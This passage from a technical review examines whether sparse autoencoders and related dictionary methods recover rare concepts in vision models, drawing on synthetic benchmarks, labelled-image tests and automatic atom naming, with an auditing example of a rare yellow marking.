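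The earlier calculation shows why the tail matters. If the atoms all have a strength of about 1, even the best dictionary of size $m$ has an error of roughly $T(m)$. A dictionary with twice that error still counts as near-optimal, so it can leave out any atom that would reduce the error by less than about $T(m)$. For the yellow square, the guarantee therefore requires a nearly complete dictionary, one whose omitted concepts *together* appear less than about once in 10,000 activations, and even less often if $C$ is above 1.

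If frequencies fall as $1/i^2$, the condition becomes $i \le \sqrt{m/C}$. Even with the optimistic value $C = 1$, a dictionary of 10,000 atoms is guaranteed to recover only the 100 most common concepts. Under the allocation model of Michaud and colleagues, it would recover all 10,000, but that model assumes an ideal dictionary. The actual number is probably in between, since Peng and colleagues recovered far more atoms in simulations than they could prove recoverable.

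The second theorem also assumes that each of any two atoms sometimes appears without the other. The square never appears without an airplane, so the theorem again doesn't cover this pair. A third theorem covers families in which a specific concept always comes with a general one, and shows that a large enough dictionary has an atom that fires on each. But its threshold depends on how common the *general* concept is, and it assumes that exactly one of two specific concepts is active at a time. A marking on 1 airplane in 1,000 fits that assumption poorly, so the theorem gives little assurance that a dictionary would recover the square.

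To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on embeddings of 90 million texts. About 70% of the atoms in a dictionary of 4,096 had a close match in every larger dictionary, and 26% to 59% had a match in a dictionary trained on different data. This is good evidence against the view that SAE atoms are mostly artefacts of the training run. But the more common atoms were more likely to reappear, which is another reason for an auditor not to use reappearance as a cutoff.

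## Experiments on synthetic data with known concepts

Researchers can count the concepts that a dictionary misses if they generate the activations themselves. They choose the true atoms, usually as random directions, decide how often and how strongly each is active, and add up the active ones to produce each activation. They then run the dictionary method on the activations alone and compare its atoms and codes with the true ones. A concept counts as missed if no learned atom matches it.

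### How to score recovery

A learned dictionary comes out in arbitrary order, so the comparison starts by pairing each true atom with one learned atom. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Let $d_j$ and $z_j$ be a learned atom and its weights, and $d_j^*$ and $z_j^*$ the true ones. Two useful scores are then

$$\text{DCS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \cos(d_j, d_j^*), \qquad \text{MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathrm{corr}(z_j, z_j^*).$$

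Decoder cosine similarity (DCS) compares directions, so it depends only on the dictionary. The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) compares weights across many activations, so an error in either the dictionary or the encoder lowers it. An MCC of 1 means the codes match the true ones apart from order and scale. Other studies count the atoms that pass a threshold. In their simulations, for example, Peng and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 and an F1 score of at least 0.8 for detecting when the concept is active.

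MCC gives every concept equal weight, however rare, which makes it far more informative for an audit than explained variance. In one of the simulations below, the rarest third of the concepts account for only about 5% of the active weights. A dictionary that missed all of them could still reconstruct the activations well, but its MCC could not exceed about 0.67. MCC can be too strict, however, because it credits only one atom per concept, whereas an auditor could use a small group of atoms together.

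### Nine thousand concepts and a long tail

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, varied two things that might make recovery harder: the number of concepts, from 3,072 to 12,288, and how unevenly they occur. Their activations have 768 dimensions and about 60 active concepts each, all of similar strength. The concept with frequency rank $r$ is active with probability

$$p_r = \min(1,\ C\,r^{-\beta}),$$

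where $C$ makes the probabilities add up to 60 before the cap at 1. With $\beta = 0$, all concepts are equally common, which for 9,216 concepts means 1 in 154 activations. With $\beta = 1$, six concepts are always active and the rarest is active in about 1 of 1,500 activations, which is still nearly seven times as common as the yellow square. Each method trained on a million activations, so even the rarest concept had about 670 examples.

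Choi and colleagues' own method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning or ConSDL, has no encoder. For each batch of activations, it works as follows:

1. FISTA finds a code for each activation with the current dictionary and the usual penalty on the weights.
2. A refitting step keeps the active atoms but recomputes their weights without the penalty, which undoes the shrinkage.
3. With these codes fixed, a gradient step improves the atoms. The loss includes a penalty on atoms that are active together and point in similar directions.

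The resulting MCC values differ enormously between methods:

| Method | 6,144 concepts, β = 0 | 9,216 concepts, β = 0 | 9,216 concepts, β = 0.5 | 9,216 concepts, β = 0.7 | 9,216 concepts, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| TopK SAE | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
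| Matching-pursuit SAE | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| ConSDL | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The number of concepts affects recovery at least as much as the tail does. When concepts are equally frequent, increasing their number from 6,144 to 9,216 reduces the matching-pursuit SAE's recovery from nearly perfect to almost none. A tail steadily hurts the ReLU SAE, but it helps the TopK SAE at this size, probably because some concepts become common enough to learn. ConSDL's recovery drops slightly at $\beta = 1$, where it also uses about 128 atoms per activation, more than twice the true number.

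Some of the baseline scores are suspiciously low. At $\beta = 1$ with 9,216 concepts, the ReLU SAE's reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average activation. A well-trained SAE should easily beat that, so its score of 0.03 probably reflects failed training more than a limit of ReLU SAEs. The TopK scores are more credible because Choi and colleagues tried three values of $k$ in each setting and reported the best.

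ConSDL also takes more computation, though not a prohibitive amount. For a dictionary of 12,288 atoms on CLIP, it took about 12 times as long per patch to train as a ReLU SAE, and nearly 60 times as long to code a new patch. Coding still took only 8 microseconds per patch on one H100 GPU, so coding every patch of the 50,000 images in the running example would take under a minute and a half.

### Are the rarest concepts among those recovered?

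Choi and colleagues report averages over all concepts and the number of atoms that never fire, but no separate score for the rarest concepts. A high average still limits how poorly those concepts could have been recovered. At $\beta = 1$, about 3,000 of the 9,216 concepts are active in fewer than 1 in 1,000 activations. Even if ConSDL had recovered all the others perfectly, the average MCC for these rare concepts would be about 0.76. The TopK SAE's average of 0.23 is so low that it could have missed every one of them.

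*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) divides 16,384 synthetic concepts into five groups by frequency and scores each group separately. It counts a concept as covered if some atom has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Standard ways of reviving inactive atoms improved recovery even for rare concepts, and BeFOND, the method the paper proposes, had the highest coverage and F1 in all five groups. The per-group results come from a single training run, and the methods did not all use the same number of active atoms.

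*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports more discouraging results on data with 3,200 concepts packed into 100 dimensions and 20 concepts active at a time. When frequencies varied, every type of SAE captured only the most common concepts, as expected from a loss that gives rare ones so little weight. When frequencies were equal, TopK recovered the concepts almost perfectly, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, despite explaining about 70% of the variance. TopK failed almost completely on Choi and colleagues' 9,216 equally common concepts, so there is good reason not to generalise from one synthetic dataset.

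Rare concepts can have an advantage if they are strong enough. In *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025), one group of concepts is active in 2% of samples with a typical strength of 1, and another in 20% with a typical strength of 0.2. By the $p\,a^2$ rule, an atom for one of the rarer concepts removes 2.5 times as much error as an atom for one of the more common ones. The paper predicts that such concepts will dominate the selection in an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. But these rarer concepts are still 200 times as common as the yellow square, which would have to be about 14 times as strong for its atom to remove as much error.

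### Do the gains carry over to real images?

The true concepts behind real activations are unknown, so Choi and colleagues compared training runs with different random seeds instead. In their synthetic tests, agreement between runs correlated strongly with recovery of the true concepts (0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes). The matching-pursuit SAE was an exception with 9,216 concepts and $\beta = 1$. Its runs agreed fairly well on the wrong directions, with a DCS of 0.61 with one another but only 0.19 with the true concepts. Their codes hardly agreed (an MCC of 0.05), so an auditor who compares two runs should compare the codes as well as the atoms.

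ConSDL's codes had an average MCC between runs of 0.73 on CLIP and 0.78 on DINOv2, compared with 0.63 and 0.69 for TopK, the next-best method. In the largest CLIP dictionary, about 9,000 of ConSDL's 12,288 atoms reappeared across runs with a cosine similarity above 0.7, compared with about 4,000 for a ReLU SAE.

Many of the additional atoms seem more specific. Where the ReLU SAE had one atom for beer bottles, ConSDL had separate ones for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. When the dictionary grew from 3,072 to 12,288 atoms, ConSDL replaced its golden retriever atom with six, for features such as fur, tails and muzzle shapes, while the ReLU and TopK SAEs kept nearly the same broad atom. This is mildly encouraging, since specific concepts tend to be rarer than broad ones. But extra atoms for the parts of a common object don't help find a yellow square, and they are also to be expected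 if common concepts were using up the dictionary.

Choi and colleagues then measured how well individual atoms detect labelled classes. For each class in six image datasets, covering objects, scenes, food, textures and facial expressions, they used 50 training images to choose the best atoms. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the datasets:

| Method | CLIP, one atom | CLIP, five atoms | DINOv2, one atom | DINOv2, five atoms |
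|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| TopK SAE | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Matching-pursuit SAE | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| ConSDL | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

ConSDL's advantage in the synthetic tests almost disappears on real activations. It is best with a single atom on CLIP, but it has the lowest score of these four methods with five atoms on DINOv2. The matching-pursuit SAE, which recovered almost nothing in the harder synthetic settings, does as well as any other method. Probably the synthetic settings are much harder for SAEs than real activations are, and the labelled classes are too prominent to reveal the difference between methods. These results are therefore a weak reason to prefer ConSDL for finding whole objects, and they don't show whether it finds more rare markings.

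### Is the dictionary wrong, or only the codes?

To separate the amortisation gap from errors in the dictionary, Choi and colleagues kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. For 6,144 equally common concepts, the ReLU SAE's dictionary was nearly right (DCS 0.97), and FISTA raised the MCC from 0.78 to 0.96. For 9,216 concepts, the TopK SAE had a DCS of only 0.23, and its MCC stayed at 0.05 with FISTA. A better solver therefore does almost nothing for the codes unless the dictionary is good.

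In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in smaller simulations. In one, they mixed 100 concepts, 10 of them active at a time, into 47 dimensions and varied the number of training samples. The MCC of DL-FISTA, their version of classical dictionary learning with FISTA, rose from about 0.5 with 100 samples to about 0.98 with 1,000. TopK and ReLU SAEs levelled off at about 0.35 to 0.45, even with 100,000 samples, and a JumpReLU SAE fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1 as the number of samples grew.

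Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the SAEs' poor recovery to their dictionaries, since running FISTA on those dictionaries generally improved recovery very little. TopK is an exception at this size. Its atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, but only about half of the atoms it activated were correct, so most of its loss must have come from the encoder.

With 100 samples, each of the 100 concepts had about ten examples, and with 1,000 it had about a hundred. The jump from 0.5 to 0.98 therefore happened somewhere between ten and a hundred examples per concept, in an easy problem with few concepts and no long tail. The yellow square has five examples, fewer than each concept had at either sample size.

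The same conversion also casts doubt on Barin-Pacela and colleagues' conclusion that dictionary learning fails at scale. DL-FISTA's MCC dropped to about 0.3 when the number of concepts grew to 10,000. But this experiment used 5,000 samples at every size, so with 10,000 concepts, each had only about five examples. ConSDL had an MCC of 0.94 with 12,288 equally common concepts, each with almost 5,000 examples. ConSDL also differs in its refitting and its penalty on similar atoms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, but a shortage of examples could easily explain much of the drop. For rare concepts, such a shortage would be a worse problem than scale, because a better algorithm can't supply more examples.

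With the true dictionary, FISTA stayed above 0.95 at every size. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also found that, as a rough rule, the activations need at least about $2k\ln(m/k)$ dimensions for this to work, where $m$ is the number of concepts and $k$ is the number active at once. By this rule, Choi and colleagues' test with 9,216 concepts needs about 600 dimensions and has 768, so it is solvable. The test in *Sanity Checks* needs about 200 but has 100, so even a perfect dictionary might not give the right codes.

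In *Stop Probing*, Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested SAEs on combinations of concepts withheld from training. In a small example with three concepts in two dimensions, the SAEs saw the first concept with the second, and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. A larger encoder recovered the familiar combinations almost perfectly but got the new one completely wrong, because it assigned those points to combinations from training. By analogy, if an auditor adds the yellow square to a picture of a ship, an SAE that has seen the square only on airplanes might activate airplane atoms. Solving for each code separately avoids this error if the dictionary is right.

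### Nearly perfect reconstruction, almost no recovery

An auditor with real activations can measure reconstruction error but not MCC. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, shows how misleading reconstruction error alone can be. The study aimed to map when a ReLU SAE recovers a known dictionary of 256 concepts in 64 dimensions and when it merges *nested* concepts into one atom. A nested concept occurs only when its parent does, as the square occurs only with an airplane.

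Neither outcome occurred in the 200 training runs that followed the planned protocol, or in another 3,300 that used a more common training method. All 200 planned runs ended in what Plascencia calls a *diffuse* regime. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones, and most atoms pointed well away from any true concept.

No run achieved full recovery, which required a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 for all 256 concepts. That alone isn't very surprising, but the partial results are more informative. In the planned runs, the best setting matched an average of 3.6% of the concepts at that threshold. Across settings, the median concept's best atom had a cosine similarity between 0.47 and 0.73, compared with about 0.35 for a dictionary of 256 random directions. Doubling the training time in one of the better settings raised the median from 0.727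 to 0.729.

All of these runs used the basic ReLU encoder with a penalty on the weights, and the problem is close to the limit of what sparse coding can solve, because by the rule above it needs about 55 of its 64 dimensions. The diffuse regime is therefore a poor guide to how other kinds of SAE would behave. It does suggest an easy check. An auditor can count the active atoms without knowing any of the true concepts, and in Plascencia's planned runs, between 23% and 48% of the dictionary was active on a typical input.

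The study provides little evidence about rare concepts, despite its nested design. An ordinary concept is active in 1 of 32 activations, but a nested one in only 1 of 1,024, so nesting and rarity always change together. Adding more nested pairs had little effect on the scores, but so few concepts were recovered that the scores had little room to fall. Plascencia proposes a follow-up that keeps the frequencies equal.

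### Concepts that the network itself drops

Sometimes a concept is missing because the network never represented it. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a small network to compress 32 features into 8 numbers and reconstruct them. Each feature was active in 5% of inputs, but the training loss weighted errors on feature $i$ in proportion to $0.9^i$. The network represented 22 features well and dropped the 10 least important, whose directions shrank almost to zero.

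No dictionary fitted to those 8 numbers can recover the missing features. In all three training runs, Bal's best TopK SAE had an atom matching each of the other 22. Someone who scored it against the original list of 32 would report a recall of 69% and wrongly blame the SAE. This kind of miss is harmless in a shortcut audit, because a classifier can't use a concept that leaves no trace in the activations it uses to compute the label.

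The network dropped these features because they were unimportant, and all 32 were equally common. A rare feature would also contribute less to the average loss, but sharing dimensions with other features adds less loss when a feature is rare. This experiment therefore can't show whether a network would drop rare features.

Bal also found that a matching atom can be useless for browsing. For 2 of the 22 features, the best atom pointed in almost exactly the opposite direction to the feature and never fired when the feature was present. In both cases the network had placed two features in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE had learned a single atom for the line. Since the SAE's weights can't be negative, the atom fired for only one feature of the pair. If the yellow square were the other feature, the atom's top images would show only its partner. An auditor could look for the square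 among the images with the most negative scores before the ReLU.

### What the simulations assume

Most of these experiments make rare concepts easier to find than they would be in a real classifier. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the learned dictionary has as many atoms as there are concepts, so there are enough for the rare concepts as well as the common ones. Concepts also occur independently, so a rare one appears in thousands of different combinations, whereas the square always appears with an airplane. And the true directions are random, so no rare concept has nearly the same direction as a common one, though a yellow square and a yellow road sign might in a real classifier.

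The simulations also assume that activations are sums of a few fixed directions. Choi and colleagues point out that ConSDL's runs agree less on real activations than its synthetic results would suggest. Their possible explanations are that real networks have more concepts, more uneven frequencies, or concepts that don't lie along single directions. Other simplifications may make the synthetic problem too hard. For instance, if real activations contained a few strong concepts and many faint ones, an SAE might need far fewer than 60 atoms to describe most of what matters.

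None of the set-ups described here that state a frequency include a concept as rare as 1 in 10,000. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a framework for generating synthetic activations, lets researchers set the frequency and strength of each concept. Simulating the yellow square would require about 50,000 activations and a group of rare concepts that each appear in five of them, always alongside a common concept. The dictionary would also need fewer atoms than there are concepts, and the rare concepts would need to be scored separately.

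## Tests against labelled concepts in real images

Labelled photographs are a compromise between a simulation and a real audit. Nobody knows the true atoms behind a photograph, but if people have recorded which images show a striped belly, or which patches show grass, researchers can check whether any atom is active on those same images or patches. The concepts are real, but the test covers only those that people have labelled.

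### Scoring an atom against a label

Treat the atom as a yes-or-no detector. Let $TP$ be the number of labelled images on which it is active, $FP$ the number of unlabelled images on which it is active, and $FN$ the number of labelled images on which it is silent. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

Suppose an atom fires on four of the five images with the yellow square and on 16 others. Its precision is 0.2, its recall is 0.8 and its F1 is 0.32.

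At the same hit and false-alarm rates, F1 is much lower for rare concepts than for common ones. An atom that fires on 90% of the images with its concept and 1% of those without has an F1 of 0.93 if the concept is in a fifth of the images, but only 0.02 if it is in 1 of 10,000. In the second case, 50,000 images would produce about 500 false alarms and only four or five hits.

That atom might still be useful to an auditor, since F1 ignores how strongly an atom fires. *Average precision* accounts for this by sorting the images by activation and averaging the precision at the rank of each labelled image. If the five marked images rank 1st, 2nd, 5th, 10th and 50th, the precisions are 1, 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, which average 0.62. An auditor who viewed only the top five images would see the square three times.

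Researchers usually report the best score over all atoms, and a larger dictionary is more likely to contain a good match by chance. Suppose a label marks five of 50,000 images, and each atom fires on five images at random. An atom has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting a marked image, and one hit gives an F1 of 0.2. A dictionary of 128 such atoms would contain a match this good about 6% of the time, while a dictionary of 32,000 would contain about 16 on average. With common labels, even an atom that carries no information can score well. An atom that fires on every image has an F1 of 0.67 for a label that applies to half of them.

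One remedy is to subtract the score of an untrained dictionary of the same size. Another is to choose the atom on half of the images and score it on the other half, though with five marked images, only two or three marked images are left for scoring.

### Matching bird attributes to groups of atoms

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of this kind in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They used CUB, a set of bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes such as bill shape and breast pattern, and COCO, a set of everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs with 128 to 4,096 atoms on whole-image vectors from CLIP and DINOv2.

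A concept can be spread over several atoms, so they matched each label to a small group, which counts as active if any of its atoms is. Their procedure, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, builds the group one atom at a time:

1. Find the atom that best matches the labelled images not yet covered.
2. Add it to the group and mark the images on which it fires as covered.
3. Repeat, up to three atoms by default, and stop early if a new atom doesn't improve the group's F1.

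For step 1 they recommend a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision, because adding atoms can cover missed images but can't remove false alarms. Suppose atom A fires on three of the five marked images and nothing else, atom B fires on all five and three others, and atom C fires only on the two that A misses. B scores higher on ordinary F1 (0.77 against 0.75 for A), so the search picks B and stops there. A scores higher on the precision-weighted version (0.88 against 0.68), so the search picks A, then adds C and covers all five images with no false alarms.

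Groups of atoms scored higher than single atoms for every type of SAE, and scores levelled off at about three atoms. When Klotz and colleagues allowed groups of up to 20 atoms, half of the bird attributes used five or fewer.

One can also require every atom in a group to fire, as *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does. This removes false alarms rather than filling gaps. Suppose one atom fires on 2,000 images with something yellow, another fires on 1,000 images with something square, and both fire on all five marked images. By chance, both would also fire on about 40 other images. The pair's precision would then be about 0.11, compared with 0.0025 and 0.005 for the individual atoms. But a dictionary of 32,000 atoms has about 512 million pairs, so chance matches are far more likely.

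### Editing one attribute at a time

An atom can match a label without responding to the concept. With one TopK SAE of 2,048 atoms, the best match for COCO's "sports ball" had four tennis scenes as its top images, one of them with no visible ball. To detect such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to produce 2,933 pairs of bird pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a solid or a spotted breast, and 2,534 pairs of COCO scenes with and without one kind of object. Then they calculated

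$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the share of pairs in which the added attribute's group switches on, minus the share in which it switches off, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the attribute that the edit removes. If adding spots switches their group on in 40% of pairs and off in 5%, and removing the solid pattern switches its group off in 30% and on in 5%, the score is $0.35 - (-0.25) = 0.60$. The COCO edits only remove things, so $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is zero there.

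This score fell to nearly zero for untrained SAEs and for random activations, and the matching score also dropped clearly. Some popular measures failed the same check. The monosemanticity score, which rates how similar an atom's top images are, barely differed between trained, untrained and random codes, so a high average is no evidence that an SAE has learned anything. Klotz and colleagues averaged the score over all atoms, so it could still help to rank atoms within one dictionary.

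Larger dictionaries often did worse on the edited images. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's bird vectors, the matching score rose up to 2,048 atoms, but the TAPAScore peaked early and then dropped sharply. On COCO with CLIP, the TAPAScore eventually fell for every type except Matryoshka. The decline was milder with DINOv2. One likely reason for the decline is that larger dictionaries have more atoms like the tennis one, which should stay active after an edit removes the ball because the court and racket remain. Overfitting may also contribute on CUB, which has only about 6,000 training images. But reconstruction kept improving with dictionary size on COCO, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation.

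Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend dictionaries of moderate size. This advice is reasonable for common attributes but may not suit an audit for rare ones. When choosing which bird attributes to edit, they favoured the three most frequent for each body part. A dictionary of 512 atoms may represent these well and still have no atom for a marking that appears in 1 of 10,000 images.

Groups matched to attributes that the edits were supposed to leave alone also switched on or off, in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for COCO scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but an auditor who pastes a yellow square into pictures of ships should still expect some unrelated atoms to change. Pasting in a grey square of the same size would show which changes are specific to the yellow square.

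### Purple underparts

In the closest case to a rare marking, Klotz and colleagues matched a group of atoms from a TopK SAE to the attribute "purple underparts", but none of the group's top four images showed a bird with purple underparts. They attribute this failure to how few photographs in CUB show the attribute, but they don't give the share.

Rarity is a plausible explanation, but the dictionary was also very small. It had 256 atoms, of which 32 were active on each image, so the average atom was active on one image in eight. If purple underparts appeared in 1 of 200 images, an atom active on one image in eight would detect them with a precision of at most 0.04. A larger dictionary might have had a suitable atom.

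Two other examples from the same SAE seem to involve mismatches between atoms and labels. The top four images for "orange upperparts" all showed orange birds, but in three of them the orange was on the underparts, so the SAE had apparently learned the colour without its location. For "striped breast", at least one bird without the label clearly had stripes, so the error was in the label rather than the atoms.

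Labelling errors matter far more when a concept is rare. Suppose an atom fires on exactly the five images that contain the yellow square. If annotators overlook two of them, the atom's measured F1 falls from 1 to 0.75. If they also wrongly record a square in 1 of every 1,000 other images, that adds about 50 false labels in a set of about 50,000 images, and the measured F1 falls to roughly 0.1. Even with perfect labels, five examples give a very rough estimate of recall. An atom that fires on four of them has a measured recall of 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.99.

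A low score can therefore have several causes, which an auditor can partly tell apart:

| What the auditor sees | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A probe detects the concept in new images, but no atom or group does | The dictionary has no atom for it |
| A probe fails too, despite many good labels | The layer doesn't represent the concept, at least not linearly |
| A probe fails, and there are only a few labels | Undecided |
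| The atom's "false alarms" show the concept | The labels are wrong or incomplete |

If a marking is easy to copy, an auditor can settle the undecided case by editing images. The auditor could paste the yellow square into a few hundred photographs, train a probe on some of them, and test both the probe and the atoms on the rest.

### Rediscovering objects and fish parts

Klotz and colleagues trained their SAEs on the same collections that supplied the labels. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a harder test. The SAEs, each with 16,384 atoms, learned from 100 million ImageNet patches as represented by DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels. The labels came from a different dataset, ADE20K, in which people have outlined 150 kinds of object and surface. For each class, the researchers chose the single best atom on the training images and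 scored it on new ones:

| Method | Mean average precision | Classes with an average precision of at least 0.3 | Relative reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.031 | 2.6% | 0.619 |
| Principal components | 0.093 | 7.9% | 0.352 |
| ReLU SAE | 0.313 | 41.7% | 0.460 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.319 | 45.0% | 0.702 |

The SAEs did much better than the classical methods, and the Matryoshka SAE found the most classes despite having the worst reconstruction. Still, more than half of the classes, all of which people had thought worth labelling, had no atom that met even this modest standard.

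In the same study, the researchers trained SAEs on 56,300 photographs of fish and looked for ten labelled body parts. The average precision was much higher, at 0.61, and nine of the ten parts met the 0.3 threshold. Parts that filled more patches had better atoms. The researchers conclude that rare structures may need more data, targeted sampling or new algorithms.

This is the most direct evidence from real images that rarity hurts recovery, but it doesn't separate rarity from size. Nearly every fish has an eye, and the eye is rare among patches only because it is small. The yellow square is also small, but it appears in very few images, and the fish data don't measure how image-level rarity affects recovery. Ten body parts are also too few to fit a reliable curve.

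Later layers of DINOv3 gave better matches for the ADE20K classes. Most of these classes are whole objects or large surfaces, so a different layer may be best for small markings.

### Holes in the grass

When an atom for grass fires on a lawn, it often misses some patches, and neighbouring patches may use different atoms. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* attributes this partly to the usual training loss, which adds up a separate error for each patch. Shuffling the patches of every image would not change this loss, so training does not favour an atom that covers the whole lawn over one that covers scattered parts of it.

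The proposed remedy, Spatial-SAE, splits the code for patch $i$ into a smooth part $s_i$, which should resemble that of the neighbouring patches, and a local part $r_i$, which should differ from theirs. It adds to the loss

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\Big[\sum_{i \sim j} \|s_i - s_j\|_2^2 \;+\; \kappa \sum_i \|r_i\|_2^2 \;-\; \sum_{i \sim j} \|r_i - r_j\|_2^2\Big],$$

where $i \sim j$ means that two patches are neighbours, $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\kappa$ is large enough to keep it from going negative. The encoder works in two steps:

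1. It predicts the smooth part from up to 12 surrounding patches, without looking at the patch itself.
2. It subtracts what the smooth part explains and encodes the remainder as the local part.

Spatial-SAE improved the match to labelled regions for all four types of SAE on DINOv2's activations for ADE20K, with 3,072 atoms and about 16 active per patch. For TopK, the score rose from 57.5% to 65.4% of what a probe achieves, but variance explained fell sharply, from 70.4% to 52.4%. The settings chosen on ADE20K also raised scores by 1.4 to 7.1 points on COCO-Stuff, a second dataset with outlined regions.

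This trade-off may well be good for lawns and ceilings, but it could easily be bad for a small marking. Most of the lost accuracy is in fine spatial detail, which includes a yellow square the size of one patch. Since the smooth part doesn't use the patch it describes, the square can enter its own patch's code only through the local part. In the TopK version, the local part has 384 of the 3,072 atoms and two of the 16 active places, so the square would have to compete for those two places with the patch's edges and other small details.

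The evaluation wouldn't reveal such a loss. It scored each atom only on images that contain the class, so false alarms in other images didn't lower the score. An atom that fired on the yellow square and on 500 road signs in other pictures could have a perfect score. The evaluation also left out classes that a probe couldn't detect well (an F1 of 0.6 or less), which may well include many of the rarest.

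On synthetic images, Spatial-SAE recovered the known concepts better in about 96% of comparisons. The researchers avoided generating the data from their own model, but the data still had the mixture of smooth regions and local details that the method assumes.

### The network matters more than the SAE

Most of these studies examine one or two vision models, so their results may reflect those models more than SAEs. *ViSAEBench* (Gohil, Sheng and Feng) trained 60 SAEs on ImageNet activations from five vision transformers of the same size that had been trained in different ways. It measured how much of the variance in each of seven scores came from the choice of model and how much from the SAE's settings. The choice of model explained over 60% of the variance for five of the scores, and over 90% for three of those. The SAE's settings explained more than the choice of model only for reconstruction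 error.

SAEs trained on a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, had no spatial structure beyond chance, whatever their settings, while those trained on the other four networks had a great deal. *Sparse Groundings*, which tests claims about what image encoders represent, used a different method and also found that the masked autoencoder was the exception. In its other five encoders, the patches on an object carried more information about that object than the strongest control did.

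An auditor usually can't choose the network, because the classifier is already in use. Good results on CLIP or DINOv2 are therefore weak evidence about, for example, a hospital's X-ray classifier. A sensible precaution is to check that the dictionary finds a few common labelled concepts, such as wheels and windows, in the classifier itself, because a dictionary that misses these is unlikely to find a rare concept such as a yellow square.

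### Misreading an atom

Even if the dictionary has the right atom, the auditor can misunderstand it, because the patch where an atom fires may not contain what made it fire. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe an atom in CLIP that they call "Despair". In one picture, it fires most strongly on a patch of floor, but the cause is a heap of spilled pills elsewhere, and it fires only if the picture also contains a frowning face.

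They found such causes by tracing the atom's activation back through the network to the input patches. To check the method, they inserted patches into a blank image, ranked either by traced influence or by where the atom fired. The atom recovered its activity sooner when they ranked the patches by traced influence. They also inspected the first 100 atoms at each layer by hand. At layer 22, near the end of the network, about 14% fired in a different place from their cause, while hardly any did before layer 9.

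*Sparse Groundings* reports that an object's identity can be read from patches outside the object in every encoder it tested. So the atom for the yellow square might activate on patches of sky. An auditor who suspects this can cover one part of the image at a time and see when the atom stops activating.

Automatic names add further errors. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, had GPT-4.1 name SAE atoms from example images, then asked it to use each name to predict which new images activate the atom. They used equal numbers of active and inactive images, so an F1 of about 0.5 is what guessing would give. The score depended heavily on which examples the model saw:

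| Examples shown | Synthetic faces | Tissue slides | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 active image | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 4 active images | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 24 active images | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Only the most active images | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| A random choice from the more active half | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

For real photographs, the images on which an atom fired most strongly were a poor choice for naming it because they were often outliers. For example, an atom for pale tissue may fire most strongly on empty slides, and someone who sees only the top five images could easily name it "blank slide". Looking at moderately active images as well would avoid this mistake, but a clean atom for the yellow square fires on only five images.

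When the direction came from a probe for a known facial attribute, the automatic name scored 0.85, close to the correct name's 0.88. GPT-4.1 can therefore name a clean concept quite well, and some of the lower scores probably come from atoms that have no short, accurate description.

Even a good score on balanced sets means little for rare concepts. Suppose a name matches 70% of the images that activate an atom and 30% of the others. Its precision on a balanced set is 0.7. If the atom is active on 1 of 10,000 images, searching all 50,000 with that name would return about 15,000 images, of which three or four would activate the atom.

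Scores for automatic names are also hard to compare between studies. For SAEs on language models, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports that choices in the naming and scoring procedure together changed the results more than the type of SAE did.

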